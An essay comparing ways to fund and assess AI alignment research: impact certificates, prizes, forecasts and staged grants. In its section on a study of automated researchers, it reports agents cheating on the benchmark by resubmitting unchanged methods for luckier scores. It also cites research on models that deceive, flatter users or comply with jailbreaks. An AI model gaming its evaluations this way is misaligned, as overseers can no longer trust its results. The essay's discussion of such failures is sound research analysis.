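The biggest return came from an introductory course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Max Morawski, who ran the course, expected ten students and sold every share in the project to an investor for $300. He got 60 students, and the judges valued the project at $7,500. All of that went to the investor, who made a profit of $7,200. Somebody who had made the same modest forecast in a grant application might have been given a little more than he asked for.

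To value the course, Alexander supposed that it would run for three years and that 5 per cent of its students, or nine people, would become committed to the movement. He assumed that half of them would have found the movement anyway. Of the remaining four, he guessed that one might pledge a tenth of her income to charity and another might take up a useful career, each producing about $100,000 of value. He considered valuing the course at $100,000, although his figures add up to $200,000, but he distrusted the answer and discounted it heavily. The award came after six months of teaching but before almost all of the effects it was meant to reward, so the judges had to make a forecast much like a grant panel's.

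The judges also disagreed, as panels do, about Devansh Mehta's project, a market in impact certificates for Indian journalism that he was still building. One judge, the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold's prediction site, thought his progress was worth $50,000, but the other four gave it relatively little, and the median was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges had ended up judging an unfinished project on its prospects, with the usual suspicion of strange ideas. He offered to wait and pay up to $10,000 if it succeeded, or nothing if it failed.

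Investors were poor at guessing what the judges would want. They spent $8,000 on subsidies for a prediction market, but the judges couldn't see why it was better than the many that already existed. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built on forecasts, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000, more than all but one of the projects offered to investors. An ordinary grant to cover the site's costs would have been better for everyone.

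David Rhys-Bernard collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people about the long-run effects of seven randomised experiments. Investors paid $3,000 for shares in the study and got $2,000 back. Expert forecasters did better than academics on some measures, but forecasters in general greatly overestimated how closely long-run results would follow short-run ones. If the same is true of alignment research, an award based on six months of promising results will often go to work that leads nowhere.

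Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. Manifund, which ran the website, gave it 7 out of 10 in its review of 2023 because everything had worked as designed.

### The ACX Grants market of 2024

In the next market, Alexander first made ordinary grants totalling $1.35 million to 33 projects. Applicants he had turned down could then offer certificates to investors, and more than 50 did, in fields from biotechnology to AI alignment. Five grantmakers agreed to consider buying certificates from successful projects a year later: the next round of ACX Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and two related funds for animal welfare and effective altruism infrastructure. Together they usually gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, but none promised to spend a particular amount on certificates.

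They agreed to price each success like this:

award = the grant the funder would have made ÷ the chance of success it would have assumed

In Alexander's example, the Long-Term Future Fund could either give $20,000 in advance to an AI safety conference with a 50 per cent chance of going well, or pay $40,000 for the certificate afterwards if it went well. Over ten such conferences, the fund would spend $200,000 either way, on ten grants or five awards.

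The terms are fair to the fund but give investors little reason to take part. An investor who backed all ten conferences at $20,000 each would also get $200,000 back, with no compensation for the risk, the year's wait or the time spent reading proposals. Investors profit only if they pick better than the funder would have, and under this market's rules they would have to direct any profit to a charity.

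Commenters on Manifund's announcement raised a harder problem. One imagined a project that costs $10. A funder gives it a 1 per cent chance of producing $100 of value, so it expects $1 of value and declines. A shrewder investor funds the project, and it succeeds. The formula then fails because the funder would not have made a grant. A commenter had suggested paying the cost divided by the original chance of success, then withdrew the idea. With the funder's 1 per cent estimate, that rule would award $1,000 for $100 of value. Paying $100 avoids overpaying, but leaves the funder no better off than if the project had never happened.

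Another commenter replied that this matters less when the funder chooses first, as ACX Grants had done. The funder can then buy the obvious bargains at cost, so investors can profit only from projects it misjudged. But investors then see only the projects the funder rejected. Manifund wrote in its review of the round that the obviously good projects had already been taken.

Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects with a combined valuation of about $200,000. This bought them roughly a quarter of the shares, so as a group they would break even only if the buyers valued the projects at $200,000 or more. Halfway through, when interest was low, Manifund recruited 24 people and gave each of them $500 of a donor's money to invest. They helped to allocate about $17,000. Some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and others disliked being told to seek a profit from charity.

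The buyers were supposed to make their awards in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which Alexander published that autumn, announces 42 new grants but no payout to the investors of 2024. He writes that he has not "gotten to the impact certificates yet", which might refer to the old certificates or to new ones. Either way, investors had to predict not only what the five funders would decide but also whether and when they would decide.

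### Too few buyers

Finding retroactive funders has been the hardest part of running these markets. According to Manifund, most donors think about what their money will make possible and are hard to interest in work that is already done. The supply of willing donors also shrank in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with the Future Fund, a large philanthropic backer of AI safety. The organisers of a separate platform, Impact Markets, tried for about two years to run such a market. After the collapse they could no longer find any retroactive funders, and the platform became GiveWiki.

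Manifund moved towards ordinary grants partly by accident. *What happened to impact markets* reports that its staff had nothing to do for six months after the launch in 2023, because the projects were still under way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested that they copy its practice of giving budgets to regrantors. By the end of 2023, Manifund had sent projects about $2 million as grants and $45,000 through certificates. Regrantors have since given out $5.1 million in total. Retroactive payments are still a very small part of their grants. In November 2025, for example, one regrantor gave about $1,000 towards a conference poster presentation that had already taken place.

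The other trials provided little support for certificates. From late 2023, Manifund ran a market for projects useful to the prediction site Manifold, in which judges offered to buy shares every month instead of once at the end. Founders refused every offer until the last round because the judges priced only the work done so far and everyone expected more to come. The judges found the task slow and dull, and fewer took part each month. The fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, but the best of them had raised nothing from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well.

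### Prizes for alignment ideas

Prizes are a form of retroactive funding in which no investor pays for the work upfront, and alignment funders have used them for several years. The AI Alignment Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran with Christiano's money from late 2017, drew more than 40 entries in its first round and paid six authors a total of $15,000. In early 2022, Christiano's Alignment Research Center asked for ways to make an AI system report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

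Such prizes require little work from entrants, who can write up an idea in days or weeks. By contrast, the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 required experiments. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges thought no entry deserved the grand prize or a second prize, and awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers paid out about a fifth of the prize money, and most entrants received no money for their work.

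In all three contests, experts judged finished pieces of reasoning or evidence, much as journal referees do. Entrants did not have to predict impact and had no reason to exaggerate it. But nobody waited to see whether a winning idea made any AI system safer, so these prizes rewarded academic impact at most.

Manifund tried to attach certificates to one of these contests, Open Philanthropy's $225,000 prize for essays on the future of AI, so that contestants could sell shares in their possible winnings. The scheme included only five essays, none of which won, and Manifund rated the attempt 2 out of 10. Investors could buy shares only after the essays were finished, so the money could not affect the work.

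### What became of past grants

In 2021, Nuño Sempere published the best-known independent follow-up of alignment grants. He looked at grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019, left out five because of conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23 after a short online search for each.

| Sempere's rating | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
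| Not as successful as hoped | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Very little information | 6 |

Eleven of the 17 grants he could judge, or 65 per cent, had met or beaten expectations. The rate would be 48 per cent if all six unknown grants failed and 74 per cent if they all succeeded. A grantee who published nothing online may have achieved nothing or may have worked in private, and a quick search does not show which.

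Readers disagreed about how to interpret the results. One thought they were so positive that the fund must be avoiding risk. Another pointed out that a count of successes gives almost no information about total impact, since a single grant could account for 99 per cent of it. Both points apply to any success rate for research of this kind. The ratings also depend on what Sempere thought the fund had expected, and a graded forecast from 2018 would have shown what it did expect.

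In *ACX Grants Project Updates*, Alexander's grantees scored their own first year from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning they had done about as well as expected. This scale favors low expectations, since a grantee who had promised a great deal and delivered half of it might score below one who had promised little. The results also leave out anyone who did not reply.

Alexander's later review, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, covers two rounds that cost about $3 million. It reports that one grantee returned the money and that another's original project failed before he found similar work at a think tank. Alexander was most impressed by lobbying organisations, including Good Ancestors, which works on AI safety policy in Australia. He credits it with helping to persuade the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety. But he suspected that lobbyists are better than scientists at sounding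 successful, and he found it hard to tell whether his science grantees' published papers had changed anything. A retrospective award based on these reports would have favoured the projects that were easiest to describe, just as the REF favours changes in policy.

In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's review of its own regrants, Richardson picks three that he considers great. He had recently joined Manifund's staff and calls his views low-confidence, and he also asks for donations in the post. Because he chose the three for having gone well, they cannot give a success rate, but they do show what he counts as success.

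The most informative example is a 2023 grant of $143,200 from four regrantors to what became Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The aim was to find out whether this approach was worth pursuing. Richardson thinks it was, and cites the papers that followed, talks at AI companies and a later grant of $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Because Timaeus would probably have found other money, he credits Manifund only with bringing it into existence several months sooner. However, much of his evidence is other people's approval, and a second funder may have been impressed partly because the first had paid. Timaeus's founder believes that the public grant did help the group raise money later.

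One of the four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored that founder. Richardson presents this as an advantage, because Hubinger knew things about the applicant that no form would have revealed. Such ties may also make outsiders hesitate to rely on the field's judgments of itself. In the 2023 trial, Chen was an investor in a betting tool, one of its judges and one of the people paying for it. He also partly owned the site that the tool served. Alexander disclosed this and left the arrangement in place. When two of Alexander's own evaluators, one of them Sempere, won grants in 2025, he cited the conflict of interest and paid for the grants together with an outside funder.

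Alexander's review contains one piece of evidence for asking applicants for a theory of impact. When reading some applications, he found the idea appealing but could not see how it would lead to anything beyond an interesting intermediate result. He writes that this criticism proved correct in almost every such case and that he should have taken it more seriously. But he was relying on memory, and people who know how a project ended tend to recall having seen it coming. If he had written down a probability each time, he could have checked his predictions against the outcomes.

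## Which design suits a philanthropic funder of alignment research

The best way to assess alignment research depends on the conditions its funders work under. Nobody can observe the catastrophe the research aims to prevent, and there may be little time to wait for results. Researchers need money before they have any results, and some of their work could do harm. A few funders deal with the same applicants repeatedly, but they have very few staff relative to the money they give away. Each of these conditions holds only in part, and a funder can use different designs where a condition does not hold.

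### A disaster that never happens

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the field's mission as preventive, meaning that it succeeds if certain outcomes, such as humans losing control of advanced AI, never occur. A team might build a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying. If no AI disaster has happened by 2040, the probe may have helped to prevent one, or there may never have been one to prevent. A university that claims to have reduced lead poisoning can compare the number of cases before and after its work, but no such comparison is possible for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

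Developers can't put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious damage just to see whether it would. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers have to study proxies instead and judge how much they reveal about alignment. A funder that assesses the research afterwards has to do the same. The table lists proxies it might use for the probe, with rough timings.

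| Proxy for success | When the funder could see it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The probe does well on tests its makers never saw | Within weeks | The tests may not resemble real use |
| Another team replicates the result | Within months | The second team may share the first team's mistakes |
| An AI company adopts the probe | After months or years, if the company discloses it | The company may like it because it is cheap, or reject a better one because it is expensive |
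| Other researchers build on it, or other funders pay for more | After a year or more | They may be following fashion, or the first funder |

Adoption by a developer is closest to what the REF means by impact, because someone outside the research team has changed their practice. But a company can run the probe on every model without becoming safer, just as a school policy can draw on research without helping pupils.

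Replication is more convincing when the second team works differently from the first. If two tests each have a 20 per cent chance of giving false reassurance, for unrelated reasons, both will do so 4 per cent of the time. If they share a flaw, that could rise to 20 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment evidence is especially prone to shared flaws, because researchers share assumptions and methods.

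They also warn that AI agents trained to win human approval will mostly make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers whose income depends on a proxy have a similar but weaker incentive. If a funder pays for adoption, more people will adopt the work, and some of them will be friends of the team.

### Research that a funder can judge within days

Some alignment failures already occur, and researchers can count them. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where everyone can tell whether a solution works, from fuzzy ones, where competent experts may disagree. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how quickly a funder could judge crisp work. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the team used agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that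 reduce ten known failures. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

Each method trained a small model for about half an hour. The team then scored the model on three to five tests of the failure:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

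If a perfect score is 1, a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The team combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33 per cent. The team also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

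To check whether the improvements were real, the researchers withheld one test per failure from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety, also proposed ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The team implemented the resulting 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures, and scored them on the same tests. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The more useful finding for a funder is that on three of the seven failures, none of these experienced researchers'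 ideas improved the score without failing the check on the model's other abilities. If reviewers had forecast which ideas would work, a funder could have graded their forecasts almost immediately.

Chen and colleagues suggest training models to make such forecasts, so that researchers can save expensive experiments for the most promising ideas.

They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. If a mediocre method has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize by luck, ten entries raise that to 65 per cent. A funder who offers a prize should therefore limit entries or retest the winners. The funder should also use several tests, since methods that the agents developed against a single test did not generalise.

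Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. No existing test can settle whether a theory about controlling systems much smarter than their overseers is right. Some failures have no test because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. A funder that paid only for work it could grade quickly would get more fixes for known faults and less research on unknown ones.

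### How long a funder can wait

The REF can reward a finding two decades after it was made, but an alignment funder may not have that long. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking writes that many experts now think transformative AI, powerful enough to remake society, may arrive within the next few years. The writer is uncertain about this, but thinks most of the organisation's work would be worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

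A funder can choose a design without settling when transformative AI will arrive. If it thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within five years, an assessment that takes eight years has at most an even chance of arriving in time to guide its grants. One that takes 18 months would be much more likely to arrive in time. The delay also matters to researchers, because someone who expects the world to change completely by 2029 will not work harder for an award in 2036.

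The funder still has good reason to keep records because the wait may be long. A dated forecast takes almost no effort to store, and the funder can check it in 2040 if transformative AI is still decades away. Coefficient Giving hedges in a similar way. One of its teams plans for transformative AI in the next few years, and others do work that covers a range of dates.

### Money before results

Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* gives the example of someone with a great idea for ending malaria in Senegal who needs $1 million to carry it out. A promise to pay afterwards doesn't help this person unless an investor advances the money.

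Large alignment projects face this problem on a scale that no certificate market has approached. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, while past markets raised tens of thousands of dollars. Coefficient Giving argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

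Researchers may, however, be able to fund small experiments themselves. Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid people $150 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing time to train and test models. A salaried engineer or a doctoral student with access to computing could pay that and hope to recover it through a retroactive award. If automated research becomes more common, retroactive awards could suit more of the field than they do now, though mainly work that a funder can test quickly.

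### When failure costs the backers nothing

Alignment research can do harm in several ways. A method for detecting jailbreaks may help someone write better ones. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), funders still choose alignment projects without measuring how much each one also makes AI more capable. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a persuasive but mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. A wrong result in alignment research could therefore contribute to the disaster the funder wanted to prevent, whereas in most fields it wastes time and money.

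Retroactive awards handle the risk of harm badly. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that certificates in an extremely harmful project are worth nothing, the same as certificates in a useless one. A project with even chances of doing $1 million of good and $2 million of harm therefore has a negative expected impact, but its certificates have a positive expected value.

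| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Reward to the backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project goes well | 50% | $1m benefit | $1m |
| The project goes badly | 50% | $2m harm | Nothing |
| Average | | $0.5m harm | $0.5m |

If the project costs $200,000, its backers can expect a profit of $300,000, while the expected loss to the world, including that cost, is $700,000. Backers would make money on average at any chance of success above 20 per cent, but the project would be worth doing only above 73 per cent, so between those figures the reward encourages people to back projects that should not be done.

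Researchers don't pay for harm under an ordinary grant either, but the funder weighs the possible harm before the work begins, and a funder who knew these odds would refuse. Under retroactive funding, the people who decide whether to go ahead share in the benefits of a good outcome but not in the harm from a bad one.

Denis Drescher, one of the organisers of the Impact Markets platform, replied that prize contests have the same flaw and do not routinely cause catastrophes. But most prizes have been far too small to test this, since $5 million might tempt somebody to run a dangerous experiment that they wouldn't run for $5,000. His team also said it could hide or delete certificates for risky projects. That would help, but somebody would have to assess each project in advance, as a grant panel does.

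### Paying for what was good in expectation

*Toward Impact Markets*, the early proposal for certificates, describes a remedy in which the funder pays for what the project achieved or what one could have expected of it at the start, whichever is less. The project in the table had an expected value of minus $0.5 million, so it earns nothing even if it goes well, and backers who foresee this will not fund it.

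To apply the rule, the funder must work out afterwards how good the project's prospects had been. Hindsight bias makes this difficult. A judge who sees that the project went well, and so remembers its chances as 75 per cent instead of 50, would put its expected value at

0.75 × $1m − 0.25 × $2m = $0.25m

and would pay the backers $250,000 for a gamble they should never have taken.

The rule also works only if every possible buyer follows it. The price of a certificate depends on the most that any future funder will pay, so careful funders cannot offset a careless one's effect on it. If the project costs $200,000, it becomes profitable once investors see more than a 40 per cent chance that somebody will ignore the rule and pay the full $1 million for a success. Drescher doubts that many would bet large sums on a buyer who has not yet appeared. He is probably right while funders are few and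 say clearly what they will buy, but "buy impact that you like" is a simpler rule and would therefore spread more easily.

The rule also underpays some good projects. Suppose another project is equally likely to do $3 million of good or $1 million of harm, so its expected value is $1 million. Under the rule, its backers receive $1 million if it goes well and nothing otherwise, or $500,000 on average. If the project costs $700,000, they will turn it down, although the world would have gained $300,000 on average. The funder could correct for this by paying $2 million for a success, but it would need to know the original odds to calculate that figure.

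Readers of the essay on net-negative projects suggested two other remedies. One was a deposit that backers lose if the project does harm. In the first example, a deposit of $600,000 would just cancel the backers' expected profit, but few people could lock up three times the cost of a project. The other was compulsory insurance. An insurer that had to pay for the harm would charge at least $1 million, twice what the backers expect to earn, so the project would not go ahead. Insurance works for moderate harms that somebody can measure, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and a funder that cannot observe the benefits of alignment research will often be unable to observe its harms.

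The most practical improvement is to have someone with no stake in the project write down its chances of benefit and harm before it starts, so that the judge doesn't have to reconstruct them from memory. But the funder is then relying on a forecast, which retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A small field with few staff

Alignment funders can learn from repeated dealings with applicants in a way that a national agency with tens of thousands of applicants cannot. According to estimates in the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion), the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation will together supply about nine tenths of the money that the listed funders expect to give in 2026. The bulletin notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time.

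Coefficient Giving already bases many decisions on this history. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff describes renewing past grants with a focus on expanding the best performers, and cites a decade of watching what grants did or didn't achieve. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The sum for Epoch is more than double what it received from the funder in the previous four years.

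A researcher who expects to apply again has a strong reason not to invent results, but she may also have a strong reason to hide disappointing ones. *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big* compares this kind of philanthropy to a market with many sellers and few buyers. If only the funder reading her report could pay her next year, admitting failure puts her funding at risk.

Funders also share little of what they know about track records with each other. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving post suggested that Coefficient Giving share what it knows about applicants with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Newcomers have no record, and much of the new money is going to organisations that did not exist last year. For some of these, such as Irving's, the funder can look at the founder's earlier work instead.

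The shortage of staff is easier to demonstrate. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving has 70 AI safety staff, with an average of about $14 million each to give away this year. The organisation says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and staff approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. They also closed a call for proposals because they had too few people to run it.

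Scott Alexander questioned whether the staff shortage was real. He wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. If that works, he argued, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them, which takes far longer than reading applications. The grantmaker added that the organisation couldn't re-examine every grantee's needs every few months.

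This reply is an argument against designs that require frequent full reviews, but forecasting takes little time by comparison. The bulletin reports 226 Coefficient Giving grants in 2025. If staff made three forecasts for each grant, spent 20 minutes on each forecast, and took the same amount of time to grade them, the total would be 452 hours, or about 11 weeks of one person's time.

Drescher claims a much larger saving for retroactive funding. If one project in ten succeeds, a funder that looks only at successes has a tenth as many projects to assess. But investors then have to examine all ten, and somebody has to value the success, which past judges found slow and difficult.

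### Four designs compared

The table compares the four designs against these conditions. Staff or outside experts, not applicants, make the scored forecasts. A staged grant pays for a first period of work, and the funder then decides whether to renew it.

| Condition | Free-text theory of impact | Scored forecasts on milestones | Retroactive awards | Staged grants renewed on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
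| Nobody can observe the final outcome | Explains why a proxy should matter, but nothing tests the explanation | Test whether forecasters can predict proxies | Pay for proxies, so researchers aim at them | Depend on proxies, but staff can look behind them |
| Time may be short | Available at once | First grades within months | Lessons and money may come too late | Lessons at each renewal |
| Researchers need money first | Works with a normal grant | Work with a normal grant | Need investors or savings | Pay in advance |
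| Research can do harm | The applicant can leave harm out | Can include the probability of harm | Reward bad gambles unless somebody screens projects | Let the funder stop, but not undo the damage |
| The same people apply again | Useful only if somebody rereads it | Build a record for each forecaster | Build a record of successes | Build a record of successes and failures |
| Staff are few | Quick to read | Take minutes to make, plus time for grading | Save work if investors choose well | Need a new review at every stage |

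Staged grants fit these conditions best because they pay researchers upfront and produce some evidence before the funder commits most of its money. Suppose a funder has $10 million, 20 teams apply, and a full project costs $1 million. Four of the teams would do valuable work, but nobody can tell which. If the funder picks ten teams at random and pays for their full projects, it will support two of those four on average.

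Instead, the funder could give all 20 teams $200,000 each for a first stage, at a cost of $4 million. If three quarters of the good teams and a quarter of the others produce promising early results, three good teams and four others will qualify for renewal. Giving each of the seven the remaining $800,000 costs another $5.6 million. The funder then supports three good teams to the end instead of two, for slightly less money.

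That gain depends entirely on how well early results distinguish good teams from bad ones. If both were equally likely to look promising, and the funder again renewed seven teams, an average of only 1.4 of those would be good. Staging would then be worse than choosing at random, because the funder would have spent much of its money on first stages that gave it no information. Work on known failures like those in Chen and colleagues' study can produce informative results within weeks. For theoretical work, a first stage may have to last two or three years, and the funder may have to rely on the judgement of people who understand the subject.

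Renewals can also make researchers cautious. At the NIH, grants that had funded riskier work were less likely to be renewed. An alignment funder could reduce this danger by asking whether the team learned something from the first stage, and by treating a well-run experiment with a negative result as a success. It also has to balance the length of each stage against the time available, because if transformative AI arrives in 2029, a three-year grant made now will not come up for renewal in time.

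Scored forecasts help with a different weakness, which is that the person who recommended the first grant often also judges whether it worked. If she wrote at the start that the probe had a 60 per cent chance of beating existing methods on a hidden test within a year, and a 15 per cent chance of adoption within two, she can't later claim she expected less. Over dozens of grants, her colleagues could check whether the ones she rated more highly succeeded more often.

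Retroactive awards have a smaller role. They let researchers act on ideas that a panel doubts, an advantage that Gross and Bergstrom explain with a model. This makes them suitable for cheap, low-risk work whose success a hidden test can measure, such as a new way to reduce sycophancy. The funder should publish the rules in advance and exclude dangerous lines of research from the start.

### Theories of impact as an aid to thinking

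Free-text theories of impact do poorly in the table as evidence for the funder, but they may still help the researcher. Someone who writes out how her work should lead to a good outcome may notice a missing step. The inventor of the probe might estimate a 40 per cent chance that it works on the next generation of models, a 30 per cent chance that a company adopts it if it works, and a 10 per cent chance that it then catches a dangerous lie that other checks would miss. The combined chance is 1.2 per cent. She may still go ahead, since the benefit could be enormous, but she might first ask a company what its other checks already catch.

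The funder also benefits indirectly. Coefficient Giving's investigators often reshape proposals, and they can do this better if they know what the applicant thinks the work is for. Because nobody can observe the final outcome in this field, somebody also has to explain why success on a hidden test would make a catastrophe less likely. If funders supply all the explanations themselves, through lists of approved topics, they will miss applicants who have better ones.

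Even if all this is true, it gives the funder no reason to grade the text. Once money depends on the text, the inventor has a reason to write that companies will want her probe and to leave out the 30 per cent. The exercise then trains her to persuade, and she may persuade herself. She can also skip the thinking by having a language model write the text. A funder that wants to help researchers think could discuss the theory with them after deciding to fund the work, or promise that the text will not affect the decision.

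Busy applicants may skip an exercise that doesn't count. One compromise is to add a single question to the form, asking which step is most likely to fail and what the applicant would expect to see within a year if it did. This leaves less room for boasting than an open invitation to describe benefits, and staff can turn the answer into a milestone and forecast whether the project will meet it. An applicant could still name a harmless weakness, as people do in job interviews.

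A funder could test whether writing a theory of impact leads to better research. It could ask a random half of its applicants to write one before they finish their research plans, then have reviewers compare the plans without knowing which applicants had done so.
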